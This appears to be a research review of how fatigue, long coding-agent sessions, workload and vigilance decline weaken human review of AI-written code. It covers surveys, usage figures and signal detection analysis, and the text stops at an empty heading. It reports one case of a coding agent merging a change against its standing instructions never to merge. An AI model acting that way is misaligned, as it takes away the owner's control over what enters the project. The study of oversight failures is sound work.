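# Fatigue and session length as threats to human review of AI-generated code

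## Human review of AI-written code and the ways attention can fail

Code review is the practice of reading a proposed change to a program before deciding whether to accept it. The reviewer is normally a developer who did not write the change, and looks for defects, such as a wrong calculation or a security hole, while they are still easy to fix. The work is largely close reading of code in which most lines are fine.

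Coding agents have changed how much code people review and where it comes from. A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and changes code over many steps with little human input; Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best known. One person can start several agents at once and spend hours prompting them and checking their output. A continuous stretch of this work is an agent session. The concern is that long sessions cause fatigue, a temporary loss of capacity from long work or lost sleep, and that tired people approve defects they would otherwise have stopped.

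### From prompt to merge

Davila and Nunes (2021), in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review*, described the usual steps of code review as they stood before AI agents. An author prepares a package of changed code with a description. Someone picks suitable reviewers, and the review software notifies them. Each reviewer compares the new code with the old, exchanges comments with the author, and then accepts the change, rejects it or sends it back for rework, which starts another round. On GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software, the package is called a pull request, and someone must approve it before it is merged, or added to the project.

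With a coding agent, the sequence begins earlier, when a person writes a prompt describing a task in ordinary language. The agent reads the existing code, edits files, runs the program and its tests (small programs that check whether the code behaves as expected), reads the error messages and tries again. The person may watch and redirect the agent or leave it alone. When the agent stops, its work becomes a pull request. Automated checks run on it, often including a review by another AI system. A person is then supposed to read the pull request before merging it, and the code goes out to users with the next release.

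Some developers have blocked agents from merging code. *Only the Human Merges* (Grazier, 2026) describes a project that received 2,364 commits (saved changes) in 108 days, about 22 a day, most of them by agents. The agents had written instructions never to merge, but one merged a change on 24 September. Four days later, Grazier enforced the rule with a server permission, and the server now refuses such requests. This restriction ensures that a human makes the final decision, but not that the human has read the change carefully. Carefully reading 22 commits takes a good part of the working day.

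### The session operator and the later reviewer

Two people may check the same agent-written code. The session operator prompts the agent and looks over its output as it arrives. A later reviewer, who took no part in the session, opens the pull request, perhaps the next morning.

The operator tires as the session goes on. The session has no natural break, and the most important check, on the finished change, comes at the end, when the operator has been working longest. A later reviewer can come to the same change fresh. That reviewer's fatigue depends on how many pull requests are waiting and what else they have done that day, and has little to do with the length of the operator's session.

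Unlike the operator, a later reviewer may not know what the prompt asked for. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, points out that an agent's reasoning usually disappears once the change is finished, so the reviewer has to work out what the code was meant to do as well as whether it does it. When a human wrote the code, at least one person had already thought it through, but one developer whom Osmani quotes described being "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code".

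Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that in public GitHub projects the developer who invoked the agent (the operator) was the only one to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests. The matching figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agent code has a higher rate of independent review than human code if the operator counts as an independent reviewer, but a lower rate if the operator counts as an author checking their own work. Where fatigue is the concern, there is a good case for the stricter count, because an operator who checks the work at the end of a session is already tired from it.

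A long agent run also does not necessarily mean a long human session. *The Agent That Never Merges* (Hutchison, 2026) describes a system that sorts incoming requests, plans the work and builds the changes overnight, while its owner can sleep, and leaves every merge to a person. Figures on how long agents run without help are therefore poor evidence of how long people stay at their desks.

### How much still rests on people

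Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that some components of AI research and development are becoming automated but that humans remain involved. They can be involved without reading the code, since a person can steer an agent without studying the resulting code and can approve a change without having steered the agent. According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put AI's share of the company's new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall, all of it subject to engineers' approval.

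Anthropic's Claude Code team has gone further in removing people from code review. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) reports that Claude, the company's model, both writes and reviews about 90% of the team's code. According to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), the team aims to minimise human review time without increasing incidents or reverts (merged changes that are later undone). In the process summarised in *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), each change passes through tests, several AI reviewers and a security check. A classifier then judges the change's risk and sets the number of human approvals, which can be zero.

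Evidence from outside these companies conflicts. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near 14% by early 2026, roughly the steady rate for human-written ones. Faros AI, which sells products to software teams, followed 22,000 developers and reported in March 2026 that merges without any review had risen by 31.3% as teams adopted AI. Osmani cites this figure but warns about the firm's commercial interest. The two trends could both be real, since Agarwal and colleagues tracked agent code in public projects over time, while Faros compared low and high use of AI, mostly in company teams. Neither count distinguishes careful reviews from cursory approvals.

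### Four causes of a missed defect

A reviewer might approve a faulty change at eleven at night for any of several reasons, and people often use "fatigue" loosely to mean all of them.

Time on task is how long someone has been doing the same task without a break. As it increases, people tend to get worse at detecting rare signals, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. This can happen to a well-rested person in the middle of the morning. If this is why reviewers miss defects, they should miss more as a session goes on and fewer after a pause, and the remedy is a break or a change of task.

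Breaks help much less when a reviewer has slept only four hours. The reviewer starts the day tired, so the first pull request suffers as well as the last. The harm can also appear after the session that caused it. An operator who works with agents until three in the morning may do tolerable work that night and review poorly the following afternoon. A limit on continuous session length would not address this if people took their breaks but still stayed up late. Only a limit on how late people work, or a rule against approving risky changes after a short night, would do so.

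Habituation is a weaker response to something a person meets repeatedly, and it can occur without tiredness. A reviewer who has approved two hundred sound changes from the same agent may read the next one less closely, and a week's holiday will not necessarily reverse that. Agarwal and colleagues cite one study in which individual reviewers approved more agent changes and commented on fewer as time passed. Part of such a shift may be sensible, since the agent's code may have improved and need less checking. It becomes automation complacency when reviewers check an automated system less than its error rate warrants. To counter this, a team has to change what reviewers encounter, for instance by planting known defects among the changes or telling reviewers which of their approvals later went wrong.

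The remaining cause is that reviewers receive more code than they have time to read. Suppose a reviewer can carefully read 300 lines an hour and receives 6,000 lines in a day. Reading them all would take twenty hours, so the reviewer skims or skips, however alert they are. The Faros data give some indication of the load on reviewers, with median review duration up 441.5% and agent pull requests 51% larger on average. Osmani attributes the rise in unread merges to this load, arguing that reviewers could not keep up and that no team decided to stop reviewing. Since more sleep would not help, teams need fewer or smaller changes, more reviewers, or automated checks good enough to take over part of the reading.

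Osmani remarks that a human is least reliable on the thirtieth pull request of the day. This is plausible, but it is an observation from experience, without measurements. By the thirtieth pull request, a reviewer has usually been reading for hours and is also rushing to finish. To separate the effects of fatigue and haste, an experiment would have to vary session length while holding reading speed constant, or vary reading speed while holding session length constant.

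### Sensitivity and response criterion

Even when the cause is known, a reviewer who misses more defects may have become worse at telling faulty code from sound code, or may tell them apart as well as before but be less willing to object. Signal detection theory offers a way to distinguish these two changes.

The theory treats each change under review as producing some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Sound changes produce a bell curve of suspicion around a low average and defective ones a bell curve around a higher average, with the same spread. The reviewer flags whatever exceeds a personal cutoff. The hit rate is the share of defective changes that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound changes that the reviewer flags by mistake. Two quantities follow:

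d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves; when it is zero, the reviewer is guessing. The response criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the curves. A higher c means the reviewer requires more evidence before calling something a defect.

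If a rested reviewer flags 80% of defective changes and 10% of sound ones, d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1, and c is about 0.2. Late in a long session, the same reviewer might flag only 60% of defective changes. The table gives two possible explanations for the drop, with counts for an invented batch of 1,000 changes, 50 of them defective.

| Reviewer | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Defects missed | Changes approved |
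|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.2 | 10 | 865 |
| Tired, less willing to object | 60% | 3% | 2.1 | 0.8 | 20 | about 940 |
| Tired, less able to discriminate | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 875 |

If missed defects double while false alarms fall to about 3%, sensitivity is unchanged and only the criterion has moved. If false alarms instead stay at 10%, sensitivity has dropped to about 1.5. In this second case c also rises, because the midpoint between the curves has shifted while the cutoff has stayed in place.

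A reviewer who has only become reluctant to object can recover the original performance by being strict again. But a reviewer whose sensitivity has fallen to 1.5 can return to catching 80% of defects only by flagging about 24% of sound changes, which raises the number of false alarms in this batch from 95 to about 230. Few teams would tolerate that for long. As the last column shows, approval rates, which any review tool records, rise clearly when the criterion moves but hardly at all when sensitivity falls, so a steady approval rate is weak evidence that sensitivity has held.

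Ordinary project records lack the numbers required for the formulas, since nobody knows how many approved changes were defective. Researchers get these numbers by planting defects in code and counting the reviewers who find them. A yes-or-no verdict also oversimplifies real review, because one change can contain several defects and a reviewer may flag it for the wrong one.

### The chain of claims

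The argument that long agent sessions harm software users depends on four claims all being true: sessions are long, long sessions tire people, tired people miss more defects, and nothing later catches those defects. There appears to be no published experiment that measures how missed defects vary with hours spent in an agent session, so the evidence has to come from studies that each address part of the argument.

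Tests, AI reviewers and later human readers all catch some defects, so the claim that nothing later catches them is false in its absolute form. In paddo's logs, a second AI model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. That is one developer's record, but it suggests that an extra check can be worth having and that a clean report from a single model gives little protection when the human reviewer is tired. According to paddo, the Claude Code team's merged pull requests more than doubled from June to September 2026, while the share that had to be reverted fell by more than 40%. If merged pull requests had exactly doubled and the share reverted had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would still have grown by a fifth, and a revert happens only after somebody has noticed the problem.

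*Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and 5,044 human ones from the same popular open-source projects. The odds of later needing a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for the agent pull requests as for the human ones. Each fix corrected a problem that had got through review. The ratio doesn't show whether agents introduced more defects or reviewers let more through, and it leaves out defects that nobody has found yet. The same agent that wrote the original change supplied 69.6% of the fixes, mostly as new pull requests, which add to reviewers' workload.

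## Reports of long and compulsive agent sessions

Since late 2025, many developers have described working with coding agents for much longer than they meant to. Their accounts usually combine three claims: people work longer hours with agents, they find it hard to stop, and they lose sleep. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a developer may work ten hours only to meet a deadline, and one who struggles to stop may still sleep well. Long hours and lost sleep directly affect how tired a reviewer is. Difficulty stopping affects which remedies would work, since advice to take breaks does little for someone who cannot follow it.

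### First-hand accounts

In *Agent Psychosis*, published on 18 January 2026, the software developer Armin Ronacher recalled not sleeping after a friend introduced him to Claude, and spending two months prompting it to build tools he then hardly used. He also described watching someone run a tenth parallel agent at 3 a.m. while claiming never to have been more productive, and wondered how often he was that person.

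In February, Steve Yegge, a veteran developer and blogger, wrote in *The AI Vampire* that he began to notice people overworking just after the new year. According to LeadDev's *‘Addictive’ agentic coding has developers losing sleep* (2026), he suddenly falls asleep after long sessions. Willison (2026) notes that Yegge also needs more sleep than before, so his complaint is about fatigue more than lost sleep.

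Axios' *AI agents are scrambling power users' brains* collected further cases in April. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reported spending 16 hours a day issuing commands to groups of agents. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in January that he had stayed up for 19 hours and gone to bed at 5 a.m. Quentin Rousseau, chief technology officer of the software company Rootly, could not sleep for months after switching to agents and eventually needed prescription medication. A fixed finishing time might have helped Tan more than Rousseau, who lay awake after he had stopped working.

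Some employees tell similar stories. Eren Celebi, a principal engineer at the advertising firm WPP, told LeadDev that nobody tells him to code late, but he cannot get himself to leave the computer. Doug Sims, an engineer at Paramount, keeps his day job to normal hours but loses his weekends to side projects. He isn't reviewing Paramount's code during those extra hours, but they could still leave him tired at work on Monday.

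Although these accounts are good evidence that very long sessions happen, they don't reliably show how common such sessions are. Most come from enthusiasts who chose to speak, and journalists looked for people with this experience. Developers who stop using an agent after two hours have little reason to post about it. In a talk published by IT Revolution, the speaker presented a survey in which the median developer had spent two hours interacting with AI on a recent workday. Yegge answered the same survey, and his twelve hours put him at the far end of the chart.

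### How a session keeps going

The usual explanation for these sessions starts with how quickly agents return results. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it stops, lasts about 45 seconds. The result may work, half work or be a mess, and the developer has to look at it to find out which. Research on gambling suggests that unpredictable rewards are especially good at sustaining repeated behaviour.

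A developer who gets a bad result from an agent can ask for another attempt in one sentence. At one in the morning, a tired person may not have the concentration to rewrite a function by hand, but almost anyone can type that request. In *Just one more prompt*, a commentary built largely on anonymous Reddit posts, bensadik observes that people end up coding until three in the morning by deciding forty times to go on for five more minutes, rather than by planning it at eight in the evening.

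Because each prompt takes little effort, developers may find it easy to continue an agent session even as they tire. *The Vibe Paradox* (2026), an EEG study of developers at work, found higher cognitive load with a coding agent than with AI tools that do not act on their own. The difference was greatest when developers stated what they wanted and when they monitored the resulting app.

Agents also remove interruptions that were part of programming by hand. Rebecca Koniahgari, a technical lead quoted in LeadDev's *AI coding is addictive. Engineers are paying the price* (2026), lists getting stuck, waiting for a review and running out of energy. She argues that every problem has an immediate next step with an agent, and that stopping gets harder the more progress a person sees. One developer in bensadik's collection felt one prompt away from finishing at every stage and ended up with a pull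 request of 13,758 new lines, which would take about 46 hours to read carefully at 300 lines an hour.

Many people start another agent while waiting for the first, filling time that could serve as a pause. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied a technology company of about 200 employees from April to December 2025. Willison (2026) quotes their observation that workers ran several agents in parallel and revived tasks they had long put off. Workers also sent prompts during lunch and just before leaving their desks. With enough agents running, one of them nearly always needs input. Operators can also lose track of their work, as Willison (2026) did when he could not find an entire feature that he knew he had built the day before.

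Pricing also encourages long sessions. Many subscriptions include a fixed allowance of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies meter use, and unused tokens expire at the end of each period. Karpathy told an interviewer that leftover tokens make him extremely nervous and that he rushes to use them up. Running out of tokens can also end a session, so bensadik recommends cheaper plans. One anonymous poster reported missing 88 hours of sleep in two weeks after a provider doubled the usage limit.

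Each of these steps is plausible, but the evidence for them in coding comes mostly from personal accounts. An experiment could vary the delay before a result, the number of agents or the size of the allowance, and record when people stop.

### The comparison with gambling machines

Yegge, Rousseau and many others compare agents to slot machines. Rachel Thomas of fast.ai, which teaches machine learning, gives the fullest version of the comparison in *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (2026). Thomas starts from flow, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for complete absorption in a task that matches a person's skill and gives clear feedback. Gambling researchers use "dark flow" for a similar absorption in an activity that lacks those qualities.

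Modern slot machines produce it partly through losses disguised as wins. A player who bets 20 cents across many lines and gets 15 cents back has lost 5 cents, but the machine plays its winning sounds, and the player's body responds much as it would to a real win. Thomas sees the same pattern in vibe coding, which means building software by prompting, often without reading the code. Hundreds of new lines of code look like progress, but the bugs may be found weeks later. She also argues that coders, like roulette players with a system, have less control over the outcome than they feel they have.

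Thomas cites a 2025 study by the research organisation METR to show that developers misjudge their own output. Developers in the study believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. That study tested tools from early 2025, and later results suggest that AI increases output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. It estimates that AI use raised pull requests per developer to about 1.46 times their earlier level, without an increase in the share later reverted. Pull requests are only a proxy for productivity, according to the paper, but the results still make it hard to describe the typical session at that company as a loss.

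A weaker form of Thomas's point still holds. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and found that successive AI tools, up to autonomous agents, had raised commits by a cumulative 180%. The gains were much smaller at stages closer to finished software. So a developer who judges an evening's work by the amount of new code would overrate it, even if the work was worth something.

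The claim about control has less support. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, counting a success as verified when there was hard evidence such as passing tests. Apparent novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for people with intermediate or greater expertise. Anthropic sells the tool, and its own model rated both the expertise and the outcomes. But skill roughly doubles the success rate in these data, and knowledge gives slot-machine players no comparable advantage.

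### Compulsion, absorption and pressure

Someone who codes until 3 a.m. may be unable to stop, may be enjoying the work, or may fear for their job. De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, reserve the word addiction for impaired control, continued use despite harm, and real disruption to daily life. By that standard, long hours alone are weak evidence of addiction. A compulsive user would try to stop and fail, and would continue after the work stopped being satisfying. Someone who was enjoying the work would stop when something more important came up, and would probably slow down as the novelty faded. If pressure from an employer is the cause, the late work should be on tasks the employer wants done, and hours should fall once the deadline or target is gone.

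Accounts of long agent sessions variously suggest compulsion, enjoyment and novelty. A participant interviewed for *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025) described spending whole days on small changes and still being unhappy with the result, which resembles compulsion. *Good Vibrations?* (2025), based on interviews and online posts, connects the short feedback loop with flow and joy, although its participants also got stuck in "prompt spirals", in which the agent keeps offering the same failed fix. Sims compares himself to a child in a candy shop and expects the ill effects to fade with the excitement. Karpathy's rush to spend tokens fits none of these neatly, because he wants to keep up with everyone else and no employer is making him.

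De Souza Santos and colleagues surveyed 119 software practitioners. On most of the ten questions about addiction-related behaviour, more than half answered "often" or "very often", including the questions about spending more time than intended and failing to carry out plans to rely less on AI. But when asked to describe a day without AI tools, 35 people expected little or no effect, and few described any loss of control. The researchers conclude that the use is habitual rather than compulsive.

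The survey's open question asked about losing access, so respondents had no particular reason to mention failed attempts to stop. The tick-box answers may be inflated, since a clear majority also said they frequently ignored coworkers or meetings and trusted AI to do their work. The survey covered chatbots and code completion as well as agents.

Surveys by companies are weaker still. *The AI Coding Addiction Report* (Spektor, 2026) presents answers from 305 developers recruited online by Coddy Tech, which runs programming courses. It found that 43% had kept coding with AI after hours when they meant to stop, and 32% had put off sleep. The report calls 41% "Hooked" because they agreed with at least three of four signs. One of these signs is losing track of time, which also happens to people who are merely absorbed in a task. Only 25% wished they could cut back. Programmers stayed up late long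 before agents existed, and the figures cannot show that agents made this more common without a comparison group or an earlier survey.

The Berkeley study is better evidence that employers are not the whole explanation. The company provided AI tools without requiring anyone to use them, and according to Gizmodo, employees worked more hours of the day, "often without being asked to do so". Unspoken pressure could still have played a part, since people who fear layoffs may work late without being told to.

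### Working hours and late commits

In LeadDev's 2026 survey of engineering leaders and engineers, 45% said they were working more hours a week than a year earlier, up from 38% in 2025. Among the most senior engineers, the share rose from 28% to 53%. Respondents compared their hours from memory, and the figures don't show how much those hours rose. Since 38% already reported longer hours in 2025, agents are unlikely to account for all of the 45%.

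The most frequently repeated number is a 19.6% rise in commits made outside a developer's usual schedule. It comes from a report released in late 2025 by Multitudes, a New Zealand company that sells engineering analytics, according to Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*. Multitudes drew on more than 500 developers across several rollouts of AI tools (LeadDev, *How engineering leaders can dictate AI success*, 2026). The work took 15 months and included surveys of leaders and in-depth interviews, according to Tech Waka Podcast's *27% More Productive or Just Working Weekends?*.

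The same developers merged 27.2% more pull requests. If the 19.6% is a rise in the number of late commits, and if all commits grew in step with pull requests, then the share made out of hours fell by about 6%. Developers could have produced both numbers by committing more often at every hour, without working any later. The report does not establish that AI caused the change, and Multitudes' chief executive, Lauren Peate, points to employers who expect more output. Retelling the report, bensadik says the rise happened because the work "became harder to put down", which is not what Peate found. The data also end before the surge that Yegge and Karpathy date to the turn of the year.

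He and colleagues provide the best measurements so far. They counted an event, such as a commit or a written review, as off-hours if it fell more than five hours from the developer's usual hour in 2024. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the off-hours share of activity rose from 7% to 11%. Active weekend days rose from 0.3 to 0.6 a month, and total active days from 14.1 to 15.2. The time between a developer's first and last event of the day grew by about 40 minutes after they adopted AI, and by a little over an hour at the usage levels of April 2026.

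The researchers warn that these measures overstate any change in hours, because every additional pull request leaves another timestamp and agents can create commits while their operator is away. But they found the same pattern when they counted only opened pull requests and written reviews, which agents at the company do not author. The increase is real but modest, far short of a move to 16-hour days, although an average could hide a few people who did work that way.

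This company had told all its engineers to double their output, whether or not they had adopted AI. When the researchers compared adopters with colleagues in the same month, adoption was still associated with a rise of about two percentage points in off-hours activity. This makes it less likely that pressure to meet the target explains everything. However, developers chose when to adopt AI, and the keenest may have started working later at the same time.

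For code review, the volume of late work may matter more than the extra minutes. Pull requests and commits per developer roughly doubled over the period. If total activity also doubled, off-hours activity about tripled, since its share of the total grew from 7% to 11%.

Public code shows a smaller difference. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that 37.2% of commits containing AI-written code fell outside working hours, against 35.8% of other commits, with no consistent difference at weekends. *Do Programmers Work at Night or During the Weekend?* (2018) found that two thirds of engineers on 86 large open-source projects mainly kept office hours. *TGIF* (Karyotakis and Talos, 2025) found a slight but steady rise in the share of night and weekend commits across 4,549 GitHub projects over the past decade. Coding agents were not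 in use for most of that decade, so estimates of their effect on working hours need to allow for this older trend.

None of these studies measured sleep. Someone who commits code at midnight may get up at nine, and a person who lies awake composing prompts leaves no timestamp. The evidence for lost sleep is limited to the individual accounts and answers such as those Coddy collected.

### Session length in usage data

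The companies that make coding agents could measure sessions directly, but they have published little data on them. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, or four hours a day over a five-day week. The average does not show whether those hours come in one stretch or many, and it may include time when the agent was working and the person was elsewhere.

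Between October 2025 and January 2026, the minimum length of the longest 0.1% of turns in Anthropic's data rose from 25 minutes or slightly less to 45 minutes. Longer turns don't necessarily mean longer working sessions for people, because the operator need not be at the desk, as with the overnight builds that Hutchison describes.

A session in Anthropic's records also doesn't correspond to a person's stretch of work. A typical session has about four turns, with a median length of 45 seconds per turn, or about three minutes of agent activity. Someone working from 8 p.m. to 3 a.m. could open dozens of sessions. The June sample contains fewer than two sessions per person, which is too few to reconstruct anyone's day.

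Anthropic can link a user's requests across Claude Code sessions, so it could calculate how long people keep prompting without a break of, say, half an hour, and what time of night they stop. Neither of its reports includes such figures.

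## Laboratory studies of detection over time

The accounts of long agent sessions show that some people keep prompting and checking for many hours. This threatens code review only if people notice less as time passes. Since the 1940s, psychologists have measured how detection changes over time, mostly with tasks much simpler than reading code.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen searched for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay by watching radar screens for small blips. They were well trained and motivated, but *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter on tank crews, recounts that they missed more blips the longer a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

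Mackworth recreated the job in a laboratory with a device like a clock. A single hand moved around a plain white face in equal steps, about one a second. Occasionally it jumped two steps at once, and the observer had to press a key. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives the rate as about twelve double jumps every half hour, or one movement in 150. Observers watched for two hours with nothing else to do, so each had to find about 48 double jumps among some 7,200 movements.

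In Mackworth's 1948 results, detection dropped by about 10% within the first half hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the watch. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of this research, adds that a telephone call, a half-hour break, or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect.

### When the decline starts and levels off

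Later experiments confirmed that most of the loss comes early. Teichner reviewed the research in 1974 and found that the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. The size of the loss varied between laboratories. In three that showed observers about 30 targets an hour, the detection rate fell from roughly 85% to 75% in one and from around 70% to just over 50% in the other two.

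Performance declines much sooner in some tasks. *Beyond detection rate* (2025) describes one in which people watch a series of pictures, most shown for 0.8 seconds, and have to spot the roughly one in ten shown for 1.12 seconds. They get worse at it within three minutes.

In *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) cite a review that found declines within 5 to 15 minutes outside the laboratory, in military, medical, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding work. They interpret its large effect sizes as proof that time on task explains most of the variation in performance. This goes too far, because the statistic they use normally leaves out differences between people in studies that test the same people repeatedly.

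According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025), group averages show a smooth curve of steep loss followed by levelling off, but individuals rarely follow it. A time limit based on the average would come too late for some people and interrupt others who were still doing well.

### Sensitivity, criterion and lapses

Detection may fall over time because observers become less able to tell targets from non-targets (lower sensitivity) or because they require more evidence before reporting a target (a stricter criterion). In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found that the criterion became stricter, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell.

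In the late 1970s, Raja Parasuraman proposed that how detection changes over time depends on the task. In some tasks, observers have to compare each item with a standard held in memory. In others, *Pupillometry and the vigilance decrement* (Martin, Whittaker and Johnston, 2022) explains, each item contains all the information needed to judge it.

In an experiment published in 1979, Parasuraman had people listen to sounds for 45 minutes. In the memory task, they listened for a slightly louder tone in a series of otherwise identical tones. In the comparison task, they listened for a burst of noise that contained a tone, in a series of bursts that didn't. The sounds came either 15 or 30 times a minute. Hits and false alarms both fell in all four combinations of task and rate, which suggests that listeners adopted a stricter criterion. Sensitivity fell only in the memory task at the faster rate.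 In a second experiment, with flashing lights, sensitivity again fell only in the memory task.

*The vigilance decrement* questions whether memory explains the decline in detection. The targets in the loudness task were almost identical to the other sounds, so listeners may have responded less and less to a repeated sound. If so, the result is weak evidence about code, which varies from line to line.

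In 1995, See and colleagues meta-analyzed 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. For each condition, they divided the drop in sensitivity between the first and last periods of a watch by a measure of the unexplained variation in scores. The mean was 0.73 and the median 0.55, and sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions. They concluded that such losses were far more common than earlier researchers had believed.

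They also separated judgements about physical properties, such as loudness, from judgements about symbols, such as digits. When people compared physical properties with a remembered standard, the predicted loss rose from near zero at the slowest pace to about 1.0 at the fastest. When they compared symbols with something they remembered, which is closer to reading code, a faster pace slightly reduced the predicted loss. Parasuraman's warning about memory and speed may therefore not apply to code.

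More recent work casts doubt on some of the measured losses in sensitivity (d′), because observers in many of these experiments make hardly any false alarms. Suppose an observer finds 90% of targets with no false alarms, then becomes stricter about reporting a target and finds only 75%. The false-alarm rate cannot go below zero, so the calculated d′ falls even though the observer's ability has not changed.

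Thomson and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2016 by asking people to respond to the names of four-legged animals in a stream of words. For one group, they added the names of other animals, which are easier to mistake for targets. Comparing responses to the two kinds of animal showed that people had become stricter over time but no less sensitive. *The vigilance decrement* accepts that some reported losses of sensitivity are artefacts of this sort, but not that all are. Parasuraman, for example, had asked listeners in the first experiment to rate their confidence after every sound, which gives a better estimate of sensitivity when false alarms are few.

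Another possible explanation is brief lapses, during which a person stops taking in the display and any response is a guess. McCarley and Yamani (2021) separated lapses from the other two causes by varying how obvious the targets were. The table shows the pattern each cause would produce on its own.

| Cause | Obvious targets | Subtle targets | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter criterion | Mostly still found | Missed more often | Fall |
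| Lower sensitivity | Mostly still found | Missed more often | Stay level or rise |
| More lapses | Missed more often | Missed more often | Depend on how people guess |

McCarley and Yamani found evidence of a loss of sensitivity, a stricter criterion and lapses of attention. Later studies with the same method, cited in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, consistently found only the stricter criterion and the lapses. Researchers who applied the method to one large data set found lapses where there had appeared to be a loss of sensitivity. If code reviewers have lapses too, they will sometimes pass blatant errors that they would have recognised at once if they had been paying attention.

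*Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, by Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, came closer than most studies to testing judgements about content. The researchers told participants to imagine monitoring a computer network for malicious activity. A set of four three-digit numbers appeared every 1.5 seconds, and participants judged whether the set came from a normal source (averaging 490) or a malicious one (averaging 510). One set in five was malicious.

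Among the 180 people analysed, the hit rate hardly changed over 12 minutes. Lapses rose from about 5% to 7% of trials, but people also became slightly better at estimating the average, and the two effects partly cancelled out. The session was short and the targets were common, so the result doesn't show that people can safely do such work for hours. Gyles and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study in which people judged pairs of digits and at most 2% of the pairs were targets. In that study, the hit rate fell by about 35 percentage points between the first six minutes and the next six.

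### Depleted resources and understimulation

Researchers who favour depletion argue that watching for rare events is hard work that uses up a limited mental capacity faster than people can restore it. Participants in the network-monitoring experiment did find the work hard, rating their mental effort at about 80 out of 100. Several studies have found a steeper decline when the task was more demanding, and one found that lost sleep made the decline worse.

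Depletion does not easily explain why Mackworth's telephone call restored detection, since a call gives the observer something extra to do and should drain capacity further. Other experimenters have also seen performance improve when they made monitoring tasks more varied or engaging. In the network-monitoring experiment, participants got better at the judgement itself, which should not happen if they were running out of capacity.

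The rival explanation is that monotonous work understimulates people, so they get bored and their attention drifts to their own thoughts. This fits the effect of the telephone call and the benefits of variety, and people report more unrelated thoughts as a task goes on. But if boredom were the only cause, a harder task should hold attention better, yet making targets fainter often steepens the decline. Boredom also doesn't easily explain why participants describe the work as stressful.

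Some researchers have suggested that detection declines over time when a task demands too little or too much, but not in between. One experiment found no decline at an intermediate level of demand, but a later one did not reproduce this. Others think that people's capacity for attention stays constant, but that they gradually devote less of it to a task that offers little in return. If so, a developer with a side project open in another window has more reason to shift attention away from the review than Mackworth's observers had to stop attending to their task.

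Observers may adopt a stricter criterion even if they are not tired. They often begin by expecting more targets than appear. As they learn the true rate, they respond less often and so find fewer of the real targets. Craig examined 30 published studies in 1978 and found strong support for this account. Rest would not help much in such cases, because the observers' new expectations are accurate.

### Why people miss rare targets

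People find a smaller share of targets when targets are rare, even at the start of a session. In 1969, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report when one disc was slightly larger. A larger disc appeared in 2% to 36% of rows, depending on the condition. When larger discs were rarer, people found a smaller share of them and made fewer false alarms, so they were demanding more evidence before reporting one. They became somewhat stricter over time, especially when targets were rare, but average sensitivity did not change.

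Signal detection theory shows how large this effect could be. For an observer who wants only to give as many correct answers as possible, the best criterion is

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

where p is the share of items that are targets and ln is the natural logarithm. Take a reviewer with a d′ of 2.1, the rested reviewer in the earlier example. If half of all changes were defective, this reviewer would do best with a cutoff that catches 85% of them. If one in twenty were defective, the best cutoff would catch 36%, and if one in a hundred were, only 13%. The reviewer is equally able and equally rested in all three cases. In practice a missed security hole costs far more than a needless comment, so a sensible reviewer would flag many more changes than this formula implies.

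Expectations also carry over from earlier experience. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people who trained with frequent targets later detected more than people who trained with rare ones, regardless of how often targets then appeared. A developer who has spent months with a reliable agent might likewise be slow to adjust when a new version makes more mistakes.

### Watching an automated system for one failure

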